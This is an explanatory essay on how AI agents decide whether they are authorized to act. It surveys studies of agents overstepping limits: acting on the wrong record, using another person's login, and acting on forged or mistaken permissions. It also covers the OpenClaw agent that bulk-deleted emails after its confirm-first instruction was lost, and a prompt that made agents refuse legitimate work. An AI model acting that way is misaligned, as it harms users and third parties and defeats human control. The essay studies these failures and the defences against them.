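When the search returned the first match and gave no sign of another, the agents lacked evidence of whether another existed. The newest models did no better here than the earlier ones, and they could hardly have done so. Zhao and colleagues prove, by the same reasoning as for text-only checks, that an agent acts without asking equally often whether there are one or two matching records, if every lookup it may use returns the same results in both cases. The search tool's description also read as if the tool listed every match, so an agent that trusted it had no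 reason to ask.

When the search returned a count of two, many earlier agents ignored this evidence. In a separate test, most of them correctly answered two when asked how many records matched. Most of the agents that could report the count still acted in at least a quarter of their runs.

The agents could also tell from the count that there was a second record, which one more search call would have shown. The earlier agents acted in 8% of the runs where they opened it and in 74% of the runs where they didn't. The agents chose whether to open the record, so some of this difference may be because more careful agents were both more likely to open it and less likely to act. The newest models opened it every time and never acted.

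The note that other records might match makes it explicit that there may or may not be a second record. The earlier agents mostly acted despite the note, although most of them acknowledged, when asked, that more records might exist. The newest models usually stopped and asked. They did so about as often when only one record existed, acting in 4% to 13% of those runs. With such a search tool, an agent can't tell one record from two, so it has to ask every time or sometimes act on the wrong one.

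Some of the earlier agents' carelessness came from the bare system prompt. Zhao and colleagues added a passage telling the agent to do only what the user's words authorize, and to ask the user when a description fits several records or a record contradicts the user. With a counted second record, the rate at which the earlier agents acted fell from 54% to 9%.

The passage also stopped a lot of legitimate work. With it, 16 of the 36 agents acted on at most a quarter of the requests where only one record matched, though a few of these had often held back before. Qwen3.5-122B went from acting on all such requests to acting on none. Only seven agents used the passage selectively. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, kept acting whenever there was one record and stopped whenever the search returned a count of two. When the search results didn't reveal the second record, no agent used the passage selectively,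 because the agents had the same evidence whether there was one record or two.

Under the standard, an agent may act more freely when its action is reversible, but it should then disclose the uncertainty to the user. Zhao and colleagues also tested this disclosure, by giving 13 earlier agents a reversible action and a tool for reversing it. Agents that had held back before now acted more often. But of the 12 that acted despite a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record to the user in at most half of those runs.

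### Do agents check what the user tells them?

Ana might tell the assistant that Ben is fine with the deletion. Whether an agent checks a claim like that seems to depend on what the claim is about.

In one set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but the folder's record showed one item. The 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the claim was true acted in 28% of runs when it was false. When the user didn't say the folder was empty, they acted in 67% of the runs where a record like this one had something attached to it. The false claim made the agents more careful because it gave them something to compare with the record.

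The flight requests showed the opposite result. When the user added "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" and the search counted two, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 earlier agents that reliably acted on single records. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check what the user says about the record they are about to change, but believe what the user says about other records unless the search has displayed them. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so this is only one possible explanation. If it is right, an older agent would accept a claim like "Ben is fine with it", because nothing in the archive's record contradicts it. The newest models didn't act on a false claim of either kind.

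### Writing to the wrong customer's account

The worry about a hidden second record is realistic. In the retail part of tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark with the airline policy, agents look up a customer's account by name and zip code. The lookup returns the first match, which works in the published tasks because no two customers share both. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 of the tasks.

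When the lookup returned the newcomer first, 13 earlier agents changed the newcomer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of the conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. Neither of these two models had ever acted on a second record when the lookup included a count of the records, but this lookup did not include one.

Changing the lookup helped more than changing the agent. When the lookup returned every match, wrong-account writes fell from 13% to 4% of conversations, averaged over both orders of the two customers. But agents then read both profiles to tell the customers apart, and in 30% of conversations they revealed some of the other customer's data. A second version required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. With this version, agents made no wrong-account writes, leaked no data from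 the other customer, and completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

No writes went to the wrong account because the design prevents them when the user is honest and knows the street, as was true of the simulated user. Anyone else who knows the street would also pass the check, so a real service still needs authentication, as Zhao and colleagues point out.

Asking the user didn't always prevent errors. Across tests on the original lookup, with and without a note about further matches, the two newest models wrote to the wrong account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. In ten of these cases, the user's reply fitted both customers. In the other four, the user told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had called verified. A reply can justify an action only if it settles the open question, and the agents sometimes acted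 on replies that didn't.

### Using someone else's password

Many agents store login details in memory, so an agent shared by several people may come across one person's password while working for another. This closely resembles Moore's example of a password found on a colleague's desk.

Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Whose Credential Is It?*, using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When they pooled all users' past logins in one memory, the agent's search of that memory returned someone else's login for 85% of the apps it needed. Agents rarely used these logins. With the notes in memory worded as ordinary records of past sessions, DeepSeek's model used another person's login in none of 60 runs.

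In a harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's valid login, and listed it among the user's credentials without naming the owner. The only warning was that the username didn't match the user's details. Each of the seven models used the login in at least 28 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. When the user's own login was also available, the two models they checked almost never used the wrong one.

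Naming the owner in the notes cut misuse from 92 runs to 1 across 305 pairs of runs. So and colleagues kept the notes in each pair identical except that one version began "Earlier session for" and the owner's name. Putting the name in a label at the end of the line, such as "account owner: Norman Smith", worked less consistently. Grok 4.7 went from 28 misuses in 35 runs to none, but Claude Sonnet 5 only went from 31 to 28. Sonnet had the owner's name in its context and logged in anyway, clearly ignoring evidence. A general instruction to use only the requester's credentials was less effective than a name in the sentence, and left 13, 18 and 25 misuses for the three models tested.

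An owner's name protects people only if it is correct. When the notes wrongly named the user as the owner of the other person's login, DeepSeek's model used that login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the wrong name was in a field at the start of the line, those counts rose to 32 and 30. From this, So and colleagues conclude that the owner's name has to come from an authenticated session, which makes it a form of provenance. The three models tested also completed three to five fewer of the 35 tasks with notes of this kind than with no memory, even when the notes held only the user's own logins, though the study doesn't show that the names were the cause. An owner's name shows whose permission the agent needs but not whether that person has given it, and the study leaves out authorized delegation, where the owner has agreed to let someone else use the account.

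### The lost instruction to confirm

An agent can also lose the rule that it needs permission. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program, to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her post about the incident, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the context and lost the instruction.

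The agent then began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent's commands continue. She had to run to the computer to stop it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) reports that the agent deleted over two hundred messages.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue without confirming it. When another user suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all of those she could find but might have missed something, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The screenshot also doesn't show whether the software had passed her messages to the model before it issued the next commands,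 so the model may have ignored her orders to stop or may not have received them in time.

A controlled experiment makes the explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b the same kind of task, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards.

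The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was gone, and in 2 of the 25 where it was still there. Most of these failures therefore came from missing evidence. But the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction.

Real summaries also lose this kind of instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that summaries of 44 coding sessions kept about 81% of the user's constraints. They dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. When one agent hands work to another, limits on the agent are likewise lost while the task is kept. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the constraints by having a separate program extract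 them and attach them to the summary.

Forgetting the consent rule is worse than forgetting whether consent was given. If Ana's assistant remembers the rule but not whether Ben agreed, it can still leave the archive alone. Without the rule, it has no reason to check whether Ben agreed.

### From mistaken records to missing consent

Zhao and colleagues state that ownership and authority are outside their study, so their percentages don't measure how often an agent would delete the archive without Ben's consent. In their tasks, the agent can usually get the missing fact with one lookup or one question to the user. But consent may not be recorded anywhere the agent can look, and the user may be the wrong person to ask. An agent that has learned to be careful about duplicate names might not consider whether a second owner has agreed.

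The limit on what an agent can do without evidence still applies here, because it doesn't depend on which fact is missing. Better models can fix failures where the agent ignores a count or an owner's name, but not failures where the genuine and forged runs look the same to the agent.

Tests of permission itself show the same two kinds of failure. Cerruti and colleagues had one model keep a memory of who was allowed to do what, while a second model acted on it. In one case, a manager first allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrowed this to lunches. A later accounting entry, which gave nobody any permission, listed the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model worked this into the memory, and an order for refreshments then looked permitted. The two models tested in the acting role made no unauthorized purchases, trades or system changes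 when the memory was correct, but when it contained a false permission, they acted on it 99% of the time. Replacing the faulty memory with a correct one almost eliminated the unauthorized acts, so the fault was in the evidence rather than in how the models used it.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested the opposite case, in which the evidence settles permission. They built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as an owner's message or a line in a policy, that determined whether an action was authorized. After reading a fact that ruled out the action, four open-weight models still took it in 2% to 13% of runs. These rates are much lower than the other study's 99%, though the tasks and models differed. The results suggest that an agent with correct evidence about permission usually respects it, but not reliably enough for an irreversible act.

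Most permissions are less explicit than these. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by deleting emails when the user had only asked which ones could be deleted. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Overall, the rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). In Zhao and colleagues' tests, however, more reasoning led gpt-oss-120b to open the counted second record and stop. A count gives a model something definite to check, which an instruction with unstated limits may not do.

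The agents could also ask a simulated user questions. They exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Because the agents chose when to ask, this doesn't prove that asking lowered the rate, but the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, its software, its reasoning effort and the type of task.

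## How can an agent plan to find out whether consent was given?

An assistant that doesn't know whether Ben consents can make finding out part of its plan. Moore worked out what this takes with the example of litmus paper, which turns red in acid and blue in an alkaline solution. You can't see directly whether a solution is acid, but you can see the color of the paper. Moore calls an action a test if it has an observable result that depends on something unobservable. To learn from a test, an agent must know three things:

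- that it has just performed the test
- what the result was
- how the result depends on the hidden fact.

Someone who sees a red strip of litmus paper can't tell from it whether a solution is acid unless they also know that the strip was dipped in that solution and that red means acid. In a planner like STRIPS, a designer could declare that dipping the paper gives the agent knowledge of the acidity. Moore wanted the program to derive this from the three pieces of knowledge (the strip's color, what it was dipped in, and what red means), so that it could work out for itself which actions would serve as tests.

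Asking Ben can be a test in this sense, but the assistant has to know that it asked him about deleting this archive, that he said yes, and that he says yes only if he consents. The line "Ben says yes" in the notes file is like the strip on the table. The assistant can read it but doesn't know what question it answers or whether anyone asked one.

Unlike dipping litmus paper, which leaves the acidity as it was, asking Ben can change whether he consents. He may not have thought about the archive until the assistant asks, and on the communicative views of consent, his answer is then part of the act of consenting. On Moore's account, an agent that knows how a test affects the hidden fact can work out what is true after the test as well as what was true before. For the deletion, it only matters whether Ben consents after being asked.

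### How planners represent finding out

Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque adapted Moore's account to the situation calculus, the logic that McCarthy and Hayes had used for the safe. In this logic, do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. K(s′, s) means that an agent in situation s considers it possible that it is in s′. Let sense_f be an action that reveals whether some fact f is true. As Son and Baral (2001), in *Formalizing sensing actions*, present it, the rule is:

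K(s″, do(sense_f, s)) ≡ ∃s′ [K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = do(sense_f, s′) ∧ (f(s′) ≡ f(s))]

The last condition expresses Moore's idea that after sensing, an agent considers possible only the worlds that agree with what the sensing revealed. The rule omits this condition for actions that reveal nothing. Lespérance and colleagues combine the rule with a method for describing change that needs only one axiom for each changeable fact. Older theories also needed axioms for everything each action leaves unchanged.

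Son and Baral simplify this further. They represent a moment as the real state of the world paired with the set of states the agent thinks it might be in. Sensing f doesn't change the real state, but it removes from the set every state where f has a different value than it has in the real one.

Some planning languages let a designer describe information-gathering actions in near-English. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, use "knowledge laws" such as "*look* causes to know *doorOpened* if *facingDoor*". A robot that looks while facing away from the door learns that it isn't facing the door, but not whether the door is open. A law for the archive might be "*lookup* causes to know *consent* if *recorded*". If the record contains no decision, the assistant learns only that nobody recorded one.

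An agent must know which branch of a plan applies when it reaches that branch, so it may have to sense first. In Son and Baral's example, an agent wants to open a high-security door but doesn't know whether it is locked. Pushing the door while it is locked jams it permanently, and flipping the lock locks an unlocked door, so the agent has to check the lock before doing either.

### Programs that branch on knowledge

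A *knowledge-based program* branches on what the agent knows, as in "if you know that Ben consents, delete; otherwise ask him". The assistant can always tell which branch to take, because under the runs definition an agent knows whether it knows something.

Such a program can also skip unnecessary questions. Lang and Zanuttini (2013), in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans*, describe a machine with three components. The agent knows that the first works exactly when the other two both work, and that at least one of those two is broken. Following its program, the agent takes the components in order, tests each one only if it doesn't know whether that component works, and repairs any it knows to be broken. It can infer that the first is broken, so it repairs that one without a test and then tests the second. If the second works, the third must be broken, so the agent repairs that without a test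 too.

Lang and Zanuttini prove that these programs can be exponentially shorter than plans that branch only on the latest observation. But the agent has to work out what it knows while the program is running.

A computer can't run "if you know that Ben consents" directly, so a designer has to replace it with an equivalent condition on the assistant's local state, like the earlier rule about a note from Ana's file. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used the tool MCK to find such conditions automatically for computers that must agree on a value even though some may fail. The method worked for small models, and they found that some published protocols made the computers wait longer than necessary.

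### A plan for the archive

Ana's assistant could use this program:

```
look up the consent record
if you know that Ben consents: delete
else if you know that he doesn't: stop
else:
    ask Ben and wait until the deadline
    if you know that he consents: delete
    else: stop
```

We assume for now that nobody can forge anything, that any decision in the record is accurate, and that Ben doesn't change his mind between answering and the deletion. Under these assumptions, six states are possible when the assistant starts. The last column of this table shows what is true when the assistant deletes the archive or stops.

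| State | Consent record | Ben's reply if asked | Does Ben consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | not needed | yes |
| 2 | no | not needed | no |
| 3 | silent | yes | yes |
| 4 | silent | none | yes |
| 5 | silent | no | no |
| 6 | silent | none | no |

In state 4, Ben might have agreed on the phone with Ana and then gone on vacation. In state 6, he has never heard of the plan and doesn't see the question. State 3 includes the case where he decides only when the assistant asks.

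Each thing the assistant learns removes the states that disagree with it:

| What the assistant has learned | States left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | look up the record |
| The record says yes | 1 | delete |
| The record says no | 2 | stop |
| The record is silent | 3, 4, 5, 6 | ask Ben |
| The record is silent and Ben said yes | 3 | delete |
| The record is silent and Ben said no | 5 | stop |
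| The record is silent and Ben didn't reply | 4, 6 | stop |

The assistant follows the knowledge rule because it deletes only when Ben consents in every state that is still possible. In state 4, it stops even though he consents, because it can't distinguish that state from state 6. If it treated silence as a yes, it would also delete the archive in state 6, which would break the rule.

A planning program needs a suitable goal to find this plan. No plan can guarantee that the archive will be deleted with Ben's consent, because nothing the assistant does can make him agree. If the goal is only that the assistant never deletes without consent, doing nothing achieves it. The designer could instead ask for a plan that follows the rule in every state and deletes in as many states as possible. With this record and this one question to Ben, the best plan deletes in states 1 and 3.

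### When the reply can be forged

Suppose an outsider can send messages in Ben's name. This adds state 7, in which the record is silent, Ben doesn't consent, and a forged yes arrives. If the record is silent and the assistant receives a yes, states 3 and 7 both remain possible. The assistant still knows that it asked and what the reply was, but it no longer knows that a yes comes only if Ben consents, which is the third thing Moore requires it to know.

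The assistant's behavior depends on how the designer implemented "if you know that Ben consents". In the system without state 7, the condition "the record or the reply says yes" is equivalent to knowing that Ben consents. If the designer keeps this condition, the assistant deletes the archive in state 7. If the designer takes state 7 into account, a yes over this channel is never enough, so the assistant also stops in state 3, where Ben did agree. Asking him again over the same channel doesn't help, because the forger can answer again. The assistant needs a channel that only Ben can use.

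A designer who uses the planning languages above gets no warning about this. Lobo and colleagues assume that what the agent knows is always correct and that nobody else changes the world. A forger violates the first assumption, and Ben violates the second if he withdraws his consent by phone.

Epistemic planning, which Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Andersen developed in 2011, can represent the forgery itself. It describes an action by an *event model*, which lists the events that may be taking place, the precondition of each, and which events an agent can't tell apart. For a yes in Ben's name, there are two possible events:

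- Ben sends it, which requires that he consents.
- A forger sends it, which can happen whether or not he consents.

To update what the assistant knows, the planner combines each possible world with each event that could happen in it. If it starts with one world where Ben consents and one where he doesn't, it gets three worlds: (consent, Ben), (consent, forger) and (no consent, forger). The second is the lucky run, in which Ben happens to have agreed but the message is fake. The assistant can't tell the three worlds apart, so it doesn't know that Ben consents. Without the forger's event, only (consent, Ben) would remain, and the assistant would know.

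### How hard is it to find such a plan?

Epistemic planning can also handle goals about what other agents know. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father who has to pick up a birthday present without his daughter finding out. An orchestrator might similarly have to make sure a sub-agent knows that the orchestrator knows Ben consented.

This flexibility makes planning harder. The *plan existence problem* asks whether any sequence of the available actions leads to the goal. It is undecidable in general, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Researchers have looked for restrictions that make it decidable, often by limiting the *modal depth* of the preconditions, which is how deeply they nest uses of "knows". "Ben consents" has depth 0, "the assistant knows that Ben consents" has depth 1, and "Ana knows that the assistant knows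 that Ben consents" has depth 2.

| Depth of preconditions | What actions can change | Is plan existence decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | knowledge, and facts under conditions of depth 0 | yes |
| up to 1 | knowledge and facts | no |
| up to 1 | only knowledge | no, with two or more agents |
| up to 2 | only knowledge | no |

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the third row, which had been open. The proof uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each type of domino in the puzzle has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another on the bottom, and the goal is to determine whether dominoes of the given types can be laid in a line so that the top and bottom read the same. No program can solve every such puzzle. Achilleos turns each puzzle into a planning problem in which a plan first lays dominoes, storing the two strings as chains of possible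 worlds, and then removes matching symbols from the ends. A plan exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that decided plan existence would also solve every puzzle, which is impossible.

Achilleos notes that the problem in the third row is decidable for a single agent that always knows what it doesn't know. An agent under the runs definition meets this condition. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) describes other restrictions researchers have studied, such as allowing only event models shaped like chains or trees, or choosing a different logic.

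The archive plan avoids these difficulties because it involves one agent's knowledge of a few facts. A finished plan without loops is also much easier to check than to find, since a program can run it from each possible starting state, as in the tables.

Even decidable planning problems can be too large to solve in practice. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states of the world. Son and Baral count 2^(2ⁿ + n) combinations of a real state and a set of states the agent thinks possible, which is about 137 billion for five facts. They therefore offer approximations with only 3ⁿ states, or 243 for five facts. Lang and Zanuttini prove that deciding whether a knowledge-based program of a given size can reach a goal is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning roughly that it can take memory exponential in the size of the problem. For programs without loops, the problem is in a much easier class (Σ₃ᵖ),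 but it is still hard in the worst case. If the agent can sense but not change anything, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, or coNP-complete if the goal is only to know certain things.

### When is a question worth asking?

Asking Ben takes up his time and leaves Ana's storage full until he answers. Decision theorists weigh such drawbacks against the *value of information*, which is how much better the agent can expect to do once it has the answer.

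Suppose that freeing the storage is worth 10, that deleting the archive without Ben's consent costs 100, and that asking him costs 4. Suppose also that he consents with probability 97% and would answer truthfully. The assistant's options then have these expected values:

- **Delete without asking:** 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7
- **Ask, and delete if he says yes:** 0.97 × 10 − 4 = 5.7
- **Leave the archive alone:** 0

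An agent that only maximizes expected value would delete the archive without asking. The knowledge rule forbids this, so the assistant asks. If asking reduced the payoff by 12 instead of 4, the value of asking would be −2.3, and the assistant should leave the archive alone. The rule therefore determines whether the assistant may act without an answer, and the value of information helps it decide whether to ask. If a forger could produce the same yes, asking over that channel would have no value under the rule, because the assistant couldn't act on the answer.

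*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) defines the value of a question as the expected value of the agent's best course after the answer, minus the value of its best course without asking, minus the burden of the question. In this formula, an answer can be valuable because it changes what the agent believes or what it is authorized to do. Even if the assistant could predict with near certainty that Ben would agree, his yes would still have value because it gives permission.

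Language-model agents can estimate these values while they work. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent called REVOIR. It considers several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer a question, and asks only if asking has a higher expected value than acting at once. In a household planning test, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning agents generally asked less when they reasoned more. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) likewise weigh the benefit of a question against the mental effort it requires from the user, so designers don't have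 to tune a confidence threshold for each task.

When users could easily correct a mistake, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. This is sensible for a draft or a search, and resembles the part of the licensed-action standard that lets an agent disclose a doubt after a reversible act, but it doesn't work for a permanent deletion. REVOIR also judges actions by the user's goals. Here the user is Ana, so the harm to Ben would count only as far as Ana cared about it, unless the designer added it separately.

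### Do agents ask the right questions, and do people answer them?

An agent can also waste questions on things that don't matter. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning staff. An operator knew facts that were missing from the agent's records, for example that one vehicle had to be back by 10:00. Only some of these facts changed the best plan, though the others sounded just as important. The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so the agent couldn't ask whether there was anything else it should know.

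Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered. Their initial plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they received all the facts at the start. Most of these failures therefore came from missing information rather than poor planning.

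The agents recovered well once the operator rejected a plan. In 79 sessions with human operators, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's initial plans were unworkable, compared with 7.6% of its final plans. An assistant that deletes an archive can't try again, so initial plans are a better guide to how it would perform.

Human operators also left out more than simulated ones. After an incorrect plan, 43% of their replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. Tests with simulated users may therefore make asking look more reliable than it is. Ben might answer "sounds fine" and forget to mention that he wants to keep the wedding photos. He is less likely to forget if the assistant, when it asks, tells him exactly what it will delete and that the deletion can't be undone.

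Tang and colleagues didn't study approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. If Ben gets twenty requests a day and taps "yes" on all of them, the assistant would get a yes whether or not he wanted to keep the archive. His answer is genuine, but it no longer depends on what he wants, so the assistant learns no more about his wishes from it than from a forged one. On Bolinger's view, his tap may still count as consent, because he communicated a yes. On the mental state view, he hasn't agreed to anything, so the deletion would break the rule.

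A fixed penalty per question also understates the harm of asking, because Ben gets fatigued and each unnecessary request makes him less likely to read the next one. REVOIR doesn't account for this, since it looks only one question ahead. A designer can reduce the number of requests by having the assistant check the record first, as in the archive plan, and store Ben's answers so that it doesn't ask him the same thing twice.

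## What can signed tokens and confirmation outside the conversation establish?

If Ben answers over a channel that outsiders can also use, he needs to reply in a way that nobody else can imitate, usually with a digital signature.

To set one up, Ben's phone generates two linked numbers, a secret key that stays on the phone and a public key that anyone may have. The phone computes a signature from the secret key and a text, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the text. If even one character of the text has changed, the check fails. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly compute a signature that passes.

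Ben's signed answer can therefore reach the assistant by any route, including the notes file or another agent. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) point out in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* that you can fetch a signed message from an untrusted place and still be just as confident that the signer sent it.

The gate that forwards only authenticated user turns relies on simpler tags, which software makes and checks with one shared secret key, so anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the storage service held such a key for Ben's answers, it could recognize them, but it couldn't prove to anyone else that it hadn't written them itself.

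### From a valid signature to consent

*A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) presents a logic for working out what the recipient of a message may conclude from it. In this logic, "A believes X" means that A is entitled to believe X and may act as though X is true.

Suppose the assistant sends Ben a question that contains a nonce, a number it has never used before. His phone returns a signed statement X: "I consent to deleting archive 42, in answer to request 7391." Three rules lead from this message to his consent:

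1. **Message meaning:** if the assistant believes that K is Ben's public key, and sees X signed with the matching secret key, then it believes that Ben once said X.
2. **Freshness:** if it also believes that X is fresh, meaning that nobody sent X before the current exchange, then it believes that Ben still believes X.
3. **Jurisdiction:** if it also believes that Ben is an authority on X, then it believes X.

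In symbols, with A for the assistant and {X}K⁻¹ for X signed with the secret key:

A believes (K is Ben's key), A sees {X}K⁻¹ ⟹ A believes (Ben said X)

A believes fresh(X), A believes (Ben said X) ⟹ A believes (Ben believes X)

A believes (Ben controls X), A believes (Ben believes X) ⟹ A believes X

A message is fresh if any part of it is, so the nonce makes all of X fresh. Each step depends on assumptions, and each assumption prevents a particular failure:

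| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The public key is Ben's | The assistant takes a stranger's signature for Ben's |
| Only Ben can use the secret key | Someone who has picked up his phone agrees for him |
| The message is fresh | An outsider resends Ben's yes to an earlier cleanup |
| The text states what Ben agrees to | His yes to another question counts as a yes to this one |
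| Ben is an authority on the matter | Someone who doesn't own the archive gives permission |

Burrows and colleagues leave unencrypted, unsigned text out of their analysis because anyone can forge it. The line "Ben says yes" therefore supports no conclusion in their logic.

Designers of real protocols have missed some of these assumptions. The draft of X.509, an international standard for signed communication, suggested that in one version the recipient needn't check the timestamp on the opening message. Burrows and colleagues showed that without this check, the recipient could conclude only that the sender had said X at some time. An intruder could resend an old message and get the original sender to sign the confirmation that the recipient expected. The attack worked because the confirmation contained a number but didn't name the recipient, so the sender could sign it in a different exchange.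 A signed "yes, 7391" that doesn't mention the archive has a similar weakness.

They also found that, in the same draft, senders signed some data after encrypting it, so an intruder could remove someone's signature from a message and sign the encrypted part without being able to read it. A valid signature therefore didn't show that the signer knew what the message contained. Similarly, if Ben taps a button and his phone signs a text he hasn't read, the signature doesn't show that he knew what the text said.

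The logic assumes that the parties follow the protocol honestly and that whatever they believe when an exchange begins stays true until it ends, so it can't represent Ben withdrawing his consent by phone halfway through. Abadi and Tuttle's *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* gives the logic a new semantics, meant to clear up some confusion about its meaning.

### Who speaks for Ben?

The archive has two owners, and reports about Ben often come from other people or programs. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, provide notation for both complications. They call anything that can make a statement a principal, and count keys as principals along with people and machines. The main expressions are:

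- **A says s:** principal A makes statement s, which may be a command.
- **A ⇒ B:** A speaks for B, so if A says s, then B says s.
- **A controls s:** if A says s, then s holds.
- **A ∧ B:** A and B together, who say only what both of them say.
- **A | B:** A quoting B, so A | B says s when A says that B says s.

The storage service's rule for the archive is then (Ana ∧ Ben) controls delete. If the service receives the command under both keys, it can reason as follows:

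K_Ana says delete, and K_Ana ⇒ Ana, so Ana says delete.

K_Ben says delete, and K_Ben ⇒ Ben, so Ben says delete.

Therefore (Ana ∧ Ben) says delete, and the deletion may go ahead.

A signed note from Ana that Ben agreed establishes only (Ana | Ben) says delete, meaning that Ana says Ben said to delete. As Lampson and colleagues put it, this doesn't mean that Ben said it, since Ana could be mistaken or lying. The same is true of an orchestrator's report that Ben approved. The service can treat the statement as Ben's only if it has a further reason, such as Ben having authorized Ana to speak for him.

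Ben can give that authorization himself. Under what Lampson and colleagues call the handoff axiom, if Ben says that another principal speaks for him, then it does. This authority covers every subject, so a program that speaks for Ben could agree to anything on his behalf. Lampson and colleagues also mention narrower versions, such as speaking for someone only about one file.

They also point out that a person can reach a program only through a channel, such as a keyboard, a network connection or a key. "Ben says delete" therefore means only that the service may proceed as though Ben had said it. The link K_Ben ⇒ Ben is always an assumption about the world, which checking signatures cannot establish. The calculus also leaves out time, so the service still needs the freshness rule to detect a repeated command.

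### Which possibilities a signature rules out

Suppose the assistant's local state contains a text and a valid signature from Ben's key, and that in every run of the system only that key can produce such a signature. Under the runs definition, the assistant then knows that the key has been used to sign the text, because this is true at every moment, in any run, when the assistant has the same local state. The signature rules out only the runs in which the key holder never signed.

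Requiring a signature rules out the original forged run, because an outsider who can edit the notes file can't produce the signature. But the system may still contain runs in which someone else used Ben's phone, Ben signed without reading, or he has since changed his mind. The assistant has the same text and the same valid signature in each of these runs.

Ben may also have no registered key when Ana's assistant asks about the archive. If anyone can register the first key in his name, an outsider can do so and then approve the deletion with a valid signature. The designer has to prevent this before the first request goes out, for example by giving Ben a one-time registration code in person.

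### Asking Ben outside the conversation

An approval from outside the conversation helps only if the agent, or whoever has taken control of it, can't supply that approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes failed confirmations from a two-week test of agents. One agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked, but both answers came from the same unauthorized person in the same conversation. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email and then asked a possibly compromised chat account to confirm its own identity.

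Kodathala and colleagues add that the approval must be tied to the exact action that will run. The EU's 2018 rules for remote payments already contain a version of this requirement. The code that authenticates a payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. Someone who intercepts a code for a €20 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €2,000 to someone else.

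Agent developers can use several other mechanisms:

**OpenID's backchannel authentication**, known as CIBA, became a final specification in 2021. A program sends a request to an identity service, which contacts the user. Once the user approves on a separate device, the program receives an access token. With an extension, the request can describe one particular action, but the program's backend supplies that description. The program receives a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than the user's signature on the details.

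The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation, which lets a tool server ask the user a question through a form. Kodathala and colleagues tested elicitation against the 25 November 2025 version of the specification. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both went through once the user accepted. Nothing tied the user's answer to a particular payment. The specification tells developers to handle sensitive information in a separate URL mode, which keeps that information away from the program that displays the forms.

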